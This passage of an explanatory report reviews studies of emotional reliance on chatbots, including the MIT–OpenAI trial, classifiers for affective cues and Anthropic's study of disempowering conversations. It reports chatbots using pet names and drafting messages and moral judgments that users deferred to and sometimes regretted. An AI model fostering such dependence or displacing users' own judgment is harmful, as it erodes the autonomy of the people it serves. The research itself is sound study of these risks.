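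The coefficients for initial scores are all below 1, so people who started with unusually high scores tended to come down somewhat and people with unusually low scores tended to rise. Phang and colleagues found this in all four outcomes and suggest regression to the mean as a possible reason. An extreme score often partly reflects a bad or good day, so the next measurement tends to be closer to average even if nothing has happened to the person.

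The paper does not give the standard deviation in minutes, which makes it hard to translate the results into daily habits. If it was three minutes, the heaviest user, at 27 minutes a day, would be more than seven standard deviations above the average. The formula would then predict a final dependence score about 0.74 points higher than that of an average user who started with the same score, a substantial gap on a scale from 1 to 5. But the formula assumes that every extra minute adds the same amount, and the data come mostly from people who used the chatbot for around five minutes a day, so it is not very reliable at 27 minutes.

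The way the researchers measured outcomes could bias these estimates in either direction. The late first measurement probably lowers the dependence figure, because the regression removes any effect that the first week of use had already had. Self-report may raise it, because participants who know they talked to the chatbot far more than required may conclude that they depend on it and answer accordingly. The figure for problematic use also reflects the overlap between that questionnaire and logged minutes.

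It is also unclear how certain the March estimates are. A regression table in that version lists 981 participants but 4,896 degrees of freedom, a figure that normally equals the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. With one observation per person, it would have to be below 981. Because 4,896 is five times 981, minus nine, each participant probably entered the calculation five times, perhaps once for every round of questionnaires. Fang and colleagues don't report this, and it is inferred only from the arithmetic.

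Repeating each person's data would not change the coefficients, but it would make the sample look five times larger than it was and could make the margins of error too small by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five). In that case, a coefficient that appeared to be three standard errors from zero, which researchers would normally treat as solid, would be only about 1.3 standard errors away, which could easily be chance.

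The loneliness result is the weakest of the four, even without this problem. When the researchers added many more variables to the regression, the coefficient for usage duration fell to 0.01 and was no longer statistically significant. Adding variables doesn't always make an estimate more accurate. If using the chatbot makes people trust it more, and trusting it makes them lonelier, adjusting for trust would hide part of the effect of use. Even so, an association this small that depends on the choice of controls is weak evidence that time spent with a chatbot is a sign of loneliness.

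### The heaviest users

A regression line through all 981 people could miss a problem that affects only a few of them. To look for one, Phang and colleagues ranked the participants by total usage duration, divided them into ten groups of about 98, and calculated each group's average change between the first and last questionnaires. This analysis compares simple averages, so the doubt about repeated observations in the regression should not affect it.

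Groups with longer use tended to show decreases in socialization and increases in dependence and problematic use. These changes were statistically significant in the groups with the longest use. Phang and colleagues do not list loneliness among these changes, which fits the weak result in the regression.

These changes are concentrated among the heaviest users, and all of them are for the worse. With ten groups and four outcomes, there are forty averages, and about two would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. Chance results would be scattered across the ten groups and include both improvements and declines.

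This pattern could mean that time matters only beyond a certain amount. An operator could act on a threshold much more easily than on a slight slope, but the trial can't show where a threshold would be. Each tenth contains the same number of people, so the top tenth combines moderately keen users with the person who averaged nearly half an hour a day. A handful of extreme cases could account for much of that group's average. Phang and colleagues recommend that future research concentrate on people at this end of the range, and a study that recruited several hundred of them could look for a threshold properly.

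The heaviest users also differed from the rest in the version of ChatGPT they had. The most common combination in the top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic, and the averages for the tenths are not adjusted for this. The averages also can't show whether the heavy use or the changes came first, because both happened over the same weeks. People with fewer social contacts at the start did use the chatbot slightly more.

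In some ways the trial was a poor setting for emotional reliance to develop. About two-thirds of the participants were assigned topics to talk about, and those in the voice groups could not choose the chatbot's voice. Phang and colleagues expect that this dampened emotional use, since people mostly turn to a chatbot for comfort of their own accord. They also think 28 days may be too short for any meaningful change in well-being. Someone who comes to rely on a chatbot over a year, through a divorce or a long illness, might look like an average user in any one month.

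Novelty could have the opposite effect. Most participants had never spoken to ChatGPT before, so some of the heavy use may have been early enthusiasm. The four-week trial was too short to show whether it would have faded by the third month.

The trial also did not control for personalisation. Participants could give ChatGPT standing instructions about how to respond, and its memory of earlier conversations was on. By week four, two people in the same group may have been talking to chatbots that behaved noticeably differently. Phang and colleagues say they would like to either require or forbid personalisation in a future trial.

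### The October 2025 revision

The March 2025 version also reported findings on the kind of chatbot people used. When time spent was equal, both voice groups appeared to do better than the text group on loneliness, dependence and problematic use. But heavy users of the neutral voice appeared to do worse than comparable text users on socialization and problematic use. Personal conversations appeared to go with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

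Fang, Liu and colleagues revised *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) in October 2025, and its abstract no longer includes these findings. They report detecting no significant effects of the experimental conditions, even though the conversations differed between conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

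The earlier claims about voice and topic are therefore out of date, as is Phang and colleagues' summary of the trial, which repeats them. Any argument that speaking to a chatbot is better or worse for people than typing is also out of date if it relies on the March version.

There were grounds for doubt in March. Besides the regression above, Fang and colleagues had fitted a mixed model, a type of regression that accounts for repeated measurements from the same person, and it showed no effects of the conditions. If the other regression did count each participant five times, that would explain the disagreement, because small chance differences between the groups would have looked significant in that regression but not in the mixed model.

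Adjusting for usage duration may also have biased the comparison between conditions. The version of the chatbot can itself affect how long people talk, so participants with equal usage in different conditions may differ in other ways, despite randomisation. Suppose one participant talks to the neutral voice for fifteen minutes a day and another talks to the engaging voice for just as long. The first kept using a chatbot designed to be distant, so they probably had a strong wish to talk to something. The second may just have enjoyed the company. Matching them on minutes compares a needier person in the neutral-voice group with a less needy one in the engaging-voice group. The neutral voice could then look harmful to its heavy users even if neither voice harmed or helped anyone.

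The link with usage duration has held up better. The revised paper dropped the effects of the conditions but kept this link, which is also consistent with the results by tenths and with a simple correlation between longer use and falling socialization. The revised abstract gives no coefficients, so the figures of 0.03, −0.05, 0.10 and 0.04 should be cited as March 2025 results and are safer as a guide to direction and rough size than as precise estimates. The phrase "consistently worse outcomes" sounds stronger than the March evidence on loneliness, where the association shrank almost to nothing with more controls.

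In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues also report that users who trusted the chatbot more, or who felt more social attraction to it (roughly, liked it as company), tended to show higher dependence and problematic use. Time spent doesn't measure either trait, though people may reveal both in what they say to the chatbot.

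## Emotional language in conversations: the platform study

Phang and colleagues built a tool called EmoClassifiersV1 and ran it on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. It searches for affective cues, which are signs that emotion is shaping the exchange, such as users telling the chatbot that they trust it or enjoy its company.

### How the classifiers work

The tool is a set of 25 prompts, each containing one question for a language model to answer about a conversation. Five of the questions are broad and twenty are narrower.

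1. A separate classifier checks the language, and only English conversations go any further.
2. The model answers the five broad questions about the conversation as a whole: does it suggest loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or fragile self-esteem, or dependence on the chatbot for emotional support?
3. Each narrower question belongs to one or more of the broad ones. If the model answered yes to any of those, it goes on to the narrower question. If not, the tool skips the question and records a no.
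4. The model answers the narrower question for each message in turn, with the earlier messages as context. One yes is enough to flag the whole conversation.
5. Each user's score for a label is the share of their conversations that the tool flagged.

Twelve of the narrower questions concern what the user writes, such as asking for comfort, sharing a personal problem, or preferring the chatbot to people for emotional conversations. The other eight concern the chatbot's messages or an exchange between the user and the chatbot. The "Pet Name" label, for example, means that the chatbot called the user something like "honey", so an affectionate chatbot can raise a user's score on that label whatever the user writes. In the four-week trial, the chatbot gave more cues with the engaging voice than with the neutral voice, but users did not clearly give more cues in response.

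The model's prompts include an instruction to ignore any story that the user wants help writing. This should exclude most fiction writing, but perhaps not messages from someone who starts writing as a character without saying so.

Skipping questions reduces the computation the tool needs, since most conversations have little emotional content. But a mistake on a broad question can make the tool miss everything the narrower questions would have detected. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and acknowledge that the tool will sometimes be wrong. They do not report error rates, so comparing two groups is safer than relying on the rate for either group alone.

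### Why long conversations look more emotional

Letting one message flag a whole conversation inflates the rates for long conversations. Suppose the model mislabels one in 100 ordinary messages as a request for comfort, these errors are independent, and the conversation has already passed the broad stage. The middle column below shows how often a conversation with no real request for comfort would still get the label.

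| Messages checked | Chance of a false flag | Average score after correction (K = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 9.6% |

A talkative user could therefore look much more emotional than a terse one even if neither ever asked for comfort. In an appendix, Phang and colleagues offer a correction, which replaces the yes or no for a long conversation with a score between 0 and 1:

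> adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages checked, m is the number flagged, K is the length of a standard conversation, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The score is the chance that K messages picked at random from the conversation would include at least one flagged message. If K is 10, a 50-message conversation with one flagged message scores 0.2, and one with three scores about 0.5. Conversations shorter than K keep their original score of 0 or 1.

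As the last column shows, the correction stops longer conversations from scoring higher when the flags are random errors. But it treats genuine flags the same way. If someone writes once that they can't cope any more, in the middle of 50 messages about a tax return, that conversation also scores 0.2.

In the trial's conversations, the correction lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to the others, but people who used ChatGPT for longer still generally had more conversations with affective cues. The main results use uncorrected scores.

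For the live platform, the researchers used a variant that judges a whole conversation in one query instead of message by message, so the error rates in the table do not apply. A longer transcript still gives the model more chances to find something, and the researchers test the correction only on the trial, in the appendix.

### Whose conversations the study covered

The study compared the power users, who had each sent an exceptional number of voice messages on some day, with a control group of randomly selected people who used Advanced Voice Mode. Different parts of the analysis cover quite different numbers of people:

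| Analysis | Sample |
|---|---|
| Survey of attitudes to ChatGPT | 4,076 responses: 1,743 from power users and 2,333 from control users |
| How often each person's conversations contain cues | About 6,000 power users with more than 80% of their conversations in English |
| Whether cues become more or less common over time | Roughly the more active half of the power users, with at least 14 days of use each |
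| Whether survey answers match the labels | About 400 people with survey answers and enough English conversations |

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, refers to "nearly 40 million" interactions. This is probably the number of classifications rather than conversations, because Phang and colleagues report about 36 million classifications of just over 3 million conversations.

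The researchers labelled only voice conversations in this part of the study. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not clearly show more cues. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. If so, even the control group probably contains a larger share of such people than ChatGPT's users as a whole.

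Power users and control users gave broadly similar answers to the survey. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of each group held the first two views. Control users were slightly more likely to say they enjoyed casual conversations with ChatGPT. The survey appeared as a pop-up on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so heavy voice users who never opened the website could not have answered.

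### A small group with most of the emotional use

The groups differed more clearly in their conversations. Power users triggered every label more often than control users, and some labels more than twice as often. But most power users did not regularly have emotional conversations. For most labels, the typical power user triggered the label rarely, for instance in less than 1% of conversations, and only the top tenth triggered it regularly. A few people triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

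This concentration is the study's most useful finding, and it makes averages misleading. If 90 users have a cue in 1% of their conversations and 10 users have one in 40%, the average is 4.9%, which is far from the rate in either group. If emotional use doubled in the smaller group, the average would rise by only four percentage points. The change could be undetectable in a random sample of all ChatGPT users, who on average talk to it far less.

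The researchers ranked users separately for each label, so the 10% who most often seek support may not be the same people as the 10% whom the chatbot most often calls by a pet name. The results also don't show how many people combine several cues. Because each user's score is a share of their own conversations, someone with three flagged conversations out of four ranks above someone with 100 out of 400, even though the second person has had far more emotional conversations and might be of greater concern.

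Phang and colleagues also checked whether users who had written custom instructions, which tell ChatGPT how to respond, were more likely to be in the emotional minority. The distribution of cues was much the same for users with and without custom instructions.

### Do the labels match what users say about themselves?

The researchers compared labels with survey answers for the 400 or so people who had both. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations that received the broad emotional labels. They were also more likely to express affection, attribute human qualities to the chatbot, and seek support, and the chatbot used pet names with them more often.

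This is some evidence that the labels measure something real, although the wording of the prompts accounts for part of the match. The prompt for affectionate language includes the example of telling the chatbot that it is a great friend, and the prompt on loneliness counts referring to it as a friend. A person who calls the chatbot a friend in conversation and again in the survey has mostly given the researchers the same information twice. The higher rate of seeking support is better evidence, since people can ask for comfort without calling anyone a friend.

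Considering ChatGPT a friend is also not the same as relying on it. Someone may enjoy its company on the drive to work and not mind when it is unavailable. The survey included a question closer to reliance, about being upset at losing access temporarily, but no established scale of loneliness or dependence. The platform study can therefore connect emotional language with users' attitudes to ChatGPT, but not with their well-being.

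### Changes over three months

An operator might worry more about whether a person's conversations are becoming more emotional than about how emotional they already are. To measure this change, Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each user's conversations that triggered a label on each day, then fitted a straight line to the daily figures. Most of the lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users had rising ones.

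The rising group is hard to interpret because a few conversations can produce a steep line. If a person has one conversation a day for 14 days and asks for comfort only on days 12 and 14, the fitted line rises by about 63 percentage points over that period. It falls by the same amount if the requests come on days 1 and 3 instead. With thousands of users and rare cues, chance alone would produce some steep slopes in both directions.

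Falling slopes may also be partly due to how people entered the study. They joined after a day of unusually heavy use, and if that day fell in an unusually emotional week, their later conversations would tend to be calmer regardless of any effect ChatGPT had. The researchers acknowledge that observing people only after they become heavy users may bias the results.

The lines show a share, so they can also stay flat while the amount of emotional use grows. Someone who goes from two requests for comfort in four conversations a day to ten in twenty stays at 50%.

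### Is time spent the best predictor of emotional use?

In their discussion, Phang and colleagues claim that total usage duration predicts affective engagement with ChatGPT "more than any other factor we have found". If that is right, an operator could learn a good deal about emotional use by measuring how long people use the chatbot, without analysing what they say.

The platform study can't support such a strong claim. The researchers say they defined power users by message volume because they assumed that heavy use and emotional use go together. The comparison with control users shows that people with extreme volumes of voice messages have more emotional conversations than the average voice user. But the study doesn't compare volume with other predictors, since ChatGPT did not collect basic facts about its users such as gender or experience with AI. The study also ranks people by messages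 on one day, not by total time.

The researchers also did not look closely at light users who have mostly emotional conversations. The man who asks three times a day whether his racing heart is dangerous would never be in the power-user group. He might be in the control group by chance, but his conversations would only be counted as part of that group's average. Studying only heavy users in detail could make emotional use look more closely tied to heavy use than it is.

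The trial did not select people by how much they used ChatGPT, and its 31,857 conversations include those of people who used it little more than required. Longer use again went with more cues, so the association does not depend on how the platform study chose its power users.

The claim that duration is the best predictor remains weaker. In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations, as did people with less social contact. As one would expect, participants with personal topics also triggered more labels. Phang and colleagues present these comparisons separately and don't analyze all the factors together. Duration might prove the strongest predictor in such an analysis, but the charts alone don't establish that.

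### Heavy use without emotional language

Dependence is harder for the classifiers to detect in someone who talks to a chatbot only about practical matters. Fang and colleagues describe a similar "technology-dependent" pattern in the March 2025 version of the trial paper, with heavy practical use, little emotional language and high dependence scores.

A woman might consult ChatGPT forty times a day about what to cook, how to word a message to her landlord, and whether to take an umbrella, and panic when the service is down. The model would probably label nearly all her conversations "no" on all five broad questions. The tool would then skip the narrower questions, including the one that fits her, about distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Even if the tool applied that question, it could detect her distress only if she mentioned it to the chatbot, which she can't do during an outage.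 Her record would look like that of someone with no attachment to ChatGPT.

The trial's conversations suggest that such cases may matter. Lonelier people used more emotional language, but Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for people with higher initial scores on emotional dependence or problematic use. If emotional language were a good sign of dependence, people who already scored high on dependence should have used more of it.

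It is less clear whether the woman is *emotionally* reliant. Her score on the trial's questionnaire could reflect anxiety about facing small decisions alone, or just the inconvenience of losing a tool she has organised her day around. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) criticises existing questionnaires for mixing different kinds of reliance. It adapts the 12-item LLM-D12 scale, whose original version separates instrumental dependency (needing the chatbot for tasks) from relationship dependency (needing it as a companion). The scale's developers do not assume that either kind is a disorder.

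*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI may undermine a person's autonomy, includes a labelling guide with a different test for dependency. Under this guide, long conversations, repeated sessions and even the sharing of vulnerable content are not evidence of dependency by themselves. The classifier mainly considers what happens when the AI is unavailable, and someone who can function normally counts as not dependent. That is a better test for this woman than whether she uses affectionate words, but a transcript often won't contain the information needed to apply it.

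The technology-dependent pattern also needs to be read with care because Fang and colleagues assembled it, like their other three patterns, from separate associations. A small invented example shows how such a pattern can describe nobody:

| People | Amount of use | Topics | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Heavy | Personal | High |
| 2 | Light | Practical | High |
| 4 | Light | Personal | Low |

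In this group, heavy use and practical topics each go with high dependence, but no heavy user discusses practical topics. Both heavy users are highly dependent, compared with two of the six light users. Both people who discuss practical topics are also highly dependent, compared with two of the six who discuss personal ones.

The evidence for the practical part of the pattern has also weakened. In March 2025, the joint summary by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially with heavy use. The revised trial paper no longer supports this. People like the woman in the example surely exist, and many of the young adults surveyed by Milton and colleagues described something similar, but the trial does not show how common they are.

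### Labelling reliance instead of emotion

Later classifiers are meant to detect reliance itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Phang and colleagues cite 400 million weekly users for early 2025, and 0.15% of that would be 600,000 people.

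OpenAI's guide to this category separates healthy engagement from concerning use, such as possible signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the person's relationships, well-being or obligations. These are much stronger signs of emotional reliance than a pet name or a request for comfort. But the published figure is for "potentially heightened" attachment, which seems to be a lower threshold. A person can be very attached to a chatbot and still see their friends every weekend. OpenAI does not report how many of the people it counted showed signs of neglecting their relationships, well-being or obligations.

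The two percentages suggest that most of what these users write looks ordinary. If they sent as many messages as everyone else, about 20% of their messages would carry the label, since 0.03 is a fifth of 0.15. If they sent four times as many, the share would be about 5%. Both estimates assume that the two figures cover the same period and that OpenAI counted any user with at least one labelled message. A reviewer who read a few random messages from a flagged account might well find none with the label.

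OpenAI warns that these initial estimates may change materially. Because such conversations are rare, small differences in method can change the result a lot, and detecting a useful share of them means accepting some false positives. The company reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, but this doesn't measure how accurately the system identifies attached users. A weekly figure also can't show whether the same people appear every week or many different people each have an occasional bad week.

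OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over several messages or conversations. This approach would suit emotional reliance well, since a hundred requests for comfort might be much stronger evidence of it than one. So far, the work covers self-harm and harm to others, and it has not produced a new estimate of emotional reliance.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt outside the company in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They define "emotional reliance" as any use of an AI for emotional support, which they don't consider a problem in itself. Reliance becomes "overreliance" when it grows increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. They describe 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance and label harm separately, so they can examine how often the two occur together.

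The study used 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of the histories, or about 12 of them. Recurring combinations of the behaviours often appeared alongside harm, but the behaviours did not always lead to it.

These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%. Companion apps attract people who want a relationship or emotional support, and those willing to donate their conversations may differ from other users. The researchers also removed 41 of the original 155 histories that consisted entirely of role-play. They did this by hand, but an operator screening a companion app automatically would need software that could do it reliably.

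Five people labelled the conversations, and the researchers tested whether openly available language models could reproduce the labels. The models did so satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours in at least one configuration. This test is more open than the internal checks on EmoClassifiersV1, but choosing the best of several configurations somewhat overstates what a single system would achieve. Nguyen and colleagues caution that results for behaviours seen in only a few users may not generalise.

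They recommend that companies respond to recurring and compounding patterns rather than isolated remarks, but they have little data on how such patterns develop. Of the 130 people in the sample before role-play was removed, only 63 had usable timestamps, and half of those 63 people's histories covered about two and a half hours or less.

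## Declining effort and deference to the chatbot

Besides emotional language, two proposed signs of how a person relates to a chatbot are declining effort and deference. Effort is the work a person puts into an exchange, such as framing the question, supplying context, and checking and revising the answer. Deference means letting the chatbot's judgement replace one's own on a matter one should decide for oneself. The word "overreliance" often covers both, but a person can let the chatbot do the work and still make the decision, or do the work and still defer to the chatbot.

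The effort a user puts into a message doesn't by itself show whether they are deferring to the chatbot. Suppose a woman who has decided not to attend her cousin's wedding types "polite no to wedding invite, two lines, no reason given" and sends the result unchanged. She put in almost no effort, but she made the decision herself. Now suppose a man spends forty minutes writing 700 words about whether to move his mother into a care home. He sets out the costs, his mother's wishes and his sister's objections, asks three careful follow-up questions, and then leaves the decision entirely to the chatbot, writing, "Tell me which and I'll do it."

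### Measuring effort

| Measure | What an operator could count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | Words the person writes per message, leaving out pasted text | A short message may be all the task needs |
| Context supplied | Facts, constraints and files that come with a request | The service may already hold them from earlier conversations |
| Follow-up questions | Share of answers that the person queries or wants explained | An anxious person may ask "are you sure?" ten times without weighing any of the answers |
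| Edits | Differences between the chatbot's draft and the version the person keeps | Most people edit in another program, where the service can't see it |
| Acceptance without change | Share of drafts that the person uses as they stand | If the person says nothing more, they may have used the draft or given up on it |

Message length is the easiest of these to compute and probably the least informative. Edits and acceptance better indicate whether the user checked the answer, but chat logs rarely contain them. Researchers can learn about acceptance by asking people to keep a record. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites Ahmad's work on 621 student diaries, which found a habit of accepting AI-generated code as a "black box", without understanding how it works.

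### From 60 words to 12

Suppose a tenant writes this to a chatbot in February (60 words):

> I need to email my landlord about the damp in the back bedroom. I reported it by phone on 3 January and again last week. The tenancy agreement says he must fix it within 28 days. I want to sound firm but not hostile, because I hope to renew in June. Please draft 150 words and don't threaten legal action.

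In September she writes this (12 words):

> Boiler's broken again. Write to the landlord, same tone as last time.

Her prompts have shrunk by 80%. An operator looking for declining effort would flag her, but there are several innocent explanations:

- **Skill.** She has learned which details change the draft and has stopped typing the others.
- **Better models.** The service may have replaced its model over the summer with one that needs less instruction to write a decent letter.
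- **Memory features.** The chatbot may have stored the landlord's name, the terms of the tenancy and the tone she likes. She did that work in February and is now reusing it.
- **Voice input.** If she now speaks to the chatbot, she may give the same information in five short turns instead of one long message.
- **An easier task.** A broken boiler needs less explaining than a dispute about damp.

An operator could rule some of these out. It could compare requests of the same kind, count words per task instead of per message, check whether the drop coincides with a new model, and count the stored facts as part of the context she supplied. If effort still appeared to fall, that would show she was doing less of the writing, but she would still be deciding to complain and choosing the tone. If she had instead written "Boiler's broken again. Should I move out?" and given notice because the chatbot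 said yes, the prompt would have been even shorter, and she would have handed over the decision to move out, which is much more important than the writing.

### Effort over repeated sessions

Few studies track how much effort people put into their messages over time. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of real conversations with language models, shows that the average length of users' prompts stays roughly stable over the course of a conversation. This doesn't establish whether the tenant's prompts would normally get shorter over seven months.

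*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a 14-day study of a companion agent and models nine measures of each session. Participants' narrations became about 3.4% shorter each day, and the number of characters per turn fell by about 4.3% a day. At those rates, narrations would be 36% shorter on the last day than on the first, and turns 44% shorter. The number of turns in a conversation fell by only about 0.5% a day.

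Mean narration length fell 30%, from 70 characters in the first week to 49 in the second, but lengths varied greatly in the first week, and a few very long narrations probably raised its average. The researchers' model, which uses a logarithmic scale to reduce the influence of extreme values, estimates the drop at about 21%. People may have found quicker ways to make themselves understood, or they may have grown bored with the agent or the study, in which case shorter messages would be a sign of weakening attachment.

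Education records show a clearer decline in effort. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on how much thinking they hand to AI, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with adaptive tutoring software over ten years. Study time on problems susceptible to AI fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, and there was a lasting decline in performance on later supervised tests of what students remembered. However, the tutoring software's logs don't record how the students wrote to ChatGPT or how they felt about it.

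*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) proposes that students who repeatedly hand over their thinking to AI may become less able to think without it, and so rely on it more and practice even less. The paper calls this a "cognitive debt cycle" and presents it as a possibility raised by its findings on students' habits. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* attributes the same idea to a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and colleagues. A survey can show that students who trust AI also report less reflection, but establishing a cycle would require measuring their unaided ability several times as their use grew. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* also reports that more experienced users were not automatically more responsible, so a short prompt from an experienced user may not reflect skill.

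The best-known experiment on this subject is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study from the MIT Media Lab. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) assigned 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Each person wrote in three sessions under the same condition while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). In a fourth session, 18 of them switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided, and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

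The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly activity at different electrodes is statistically linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. When they wrote unaided in the fourth session, their connectivity was still reduced in two frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as "cognitive debt", a negative effect that continues after people stop using the tool.

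Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in their comment on the essay study that this interpretation goes further than the data allow. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, almost three times as many as it had. The analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, and the study's paper doesn't make clear how the researchers chose those tests or corrected for their number. It also defines a "significant connection" as one that is stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have weak brain activity overall. By the same kind of count, the ChatGPT group showed more engagement in one frequency band than the group without tools.

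The behavioural results have problems too. The results section and the discussion contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. Participants in that session wrote on topics they had already seen, so practice could explain some of the changes. The search-engine group also quoted its essays as well as the group without tools did, which weakens the claim that handing more work to a tool creates more debt. Stanković and colleagues think the findings may reflect where people directed their attention more than any loss of ability to learn.

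The larger problem with treating this as evidence of emotional reliance is that the researchers decided who would use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group's low effort was largely a result of that assignment, and it doesn't show that anyone had come to want or need the chatbot. None of the results described here links falling effort to emotional reliance. Emotional reliance may often involve more effort, since a person who confides in a chatbot at length puts a lot of effort into the exchange.

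### How Anthropic measured delegated judgement

There is better evidence for deference, most of it from one study. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, analyses 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations that took place on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions go against their values. It is rarely clear from a transcript what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation creates an opening for one of these things to happen. The researchers look for "actualised" cases separately, using evidence such as a user returning to say they regret sending a message the chatbot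 wrote.

To avoid reading users' conversations, the researchers used Clio, an Anthropic system in which language models do the reading:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. It kept 110,233, or 7.35%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.
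3. The larger model wrote short descriptions of the behaviour behind the ratings.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group with illustrative phrases in place of verbatim quotations.

Five of the seven scales relate to deference or emotional reliance. The last column gives the number of moderate or severe conversations the researchers grouped this way and their share of the whole sample. The true shares would be slightly higher if some rated conversations dropped out before the grouping.

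| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgement distortion potential | Occasionally asks the AI's opinion on right and wrong | Regularly treats the AI as the arbiter | Systematically hands over moral judgement | 7,883 (0.53%) |
| Action distortion potential | Seeks direction on minor decisions | Regularly delegates significant decisions | Delegates many decisions across areas of life | 13,172 (0.88%) |
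| Authority projection | Treats the AI as the authority on a particular subject | Regularly places its judgement above their own | Submits to it as a master, parent or deity | 539 (0.04%) |
| Reliance and dependency | Checks habitually, uneasy without the AI | Struggles or is distressed without it | Cannot function without it | 3,850 (0.26%) |
| Attachment | Enjoys the conversations, sense of self intact | Prefers the AI to people for emotional needs | Identity bound up with the AI | 4,150 (0.28%) |

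The other two scales cover distorted beliefs, with 7,200 moderate or severe conversations, and the user's vulnerability, with 31,222.

The two scales for delegated judgement apply only to matters that involve a person's values, such as relationships, ethics, politics and major life choices. In the labelling guide's example, a student who submits a midterm paper written entirely by the AI is rated "none" for action distortion if the paper is for a science class and "mild" if it is for an ethics class. A student can therefore put in no effort and still not count as deferring. The guide doesn't apply the rule quite consistently, because it also rates a case study written wholly by the AI as "moderate" without mentioning any ethical or personal content.

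### What the conversations contained

Severe ratings were rare. Of the three kinds of distortion, severe distortion of beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe distortion of value judgements and of actions each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Because these are shares of conversations, someone who talks to Claude ten times a day is ten times as likely to enter the sample as someone who talks to it once a day.

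About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An operator that knew only how much someone used the service would miss this difference between topics.

When users delegated actions to the AI, it most often wrote complete scripts, usually about personal relationships. In one group of conversations, users returned 50 to 100 times or more for the exact wording of romantic messages and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users asked for this direction and mostly accepted it. They also rarely argued with the AI's moral judgments of their partners, relatives and colleagues.

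Actualised distortion of actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 in the sample. In some of these, people had sent messages that Claude drafted and then felt that the words weren't theirs. The count includes only people who said so in the same conversation, so it misses anyone who regretted a message later and never told Claude. The researchers found no actualised distortion of value judgements, possibly because people seldom notice that they have adopted someone else's standards.

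### Changes over time and user ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People discussed riskier topics more often, but the share also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't explain all of the increase.

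The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause. Users may have become more willing to disclose personal troubles. Or, as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, people who had once given a thumbs down to broken code may have stopped leaving ratings, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. The data also come from a changing group of users, so they don't show any individual becoming more deferential.

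Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval was well below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted on the AI's direction against their own values. Users seem to like being told what to do except when they regret the result, although a rating covers the whole conversation and may have nothing to do with the advice. Operators therefore can't treat user satisfaction as evidence that users aren't deferring to the chatbot.

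### Why the scales are separate

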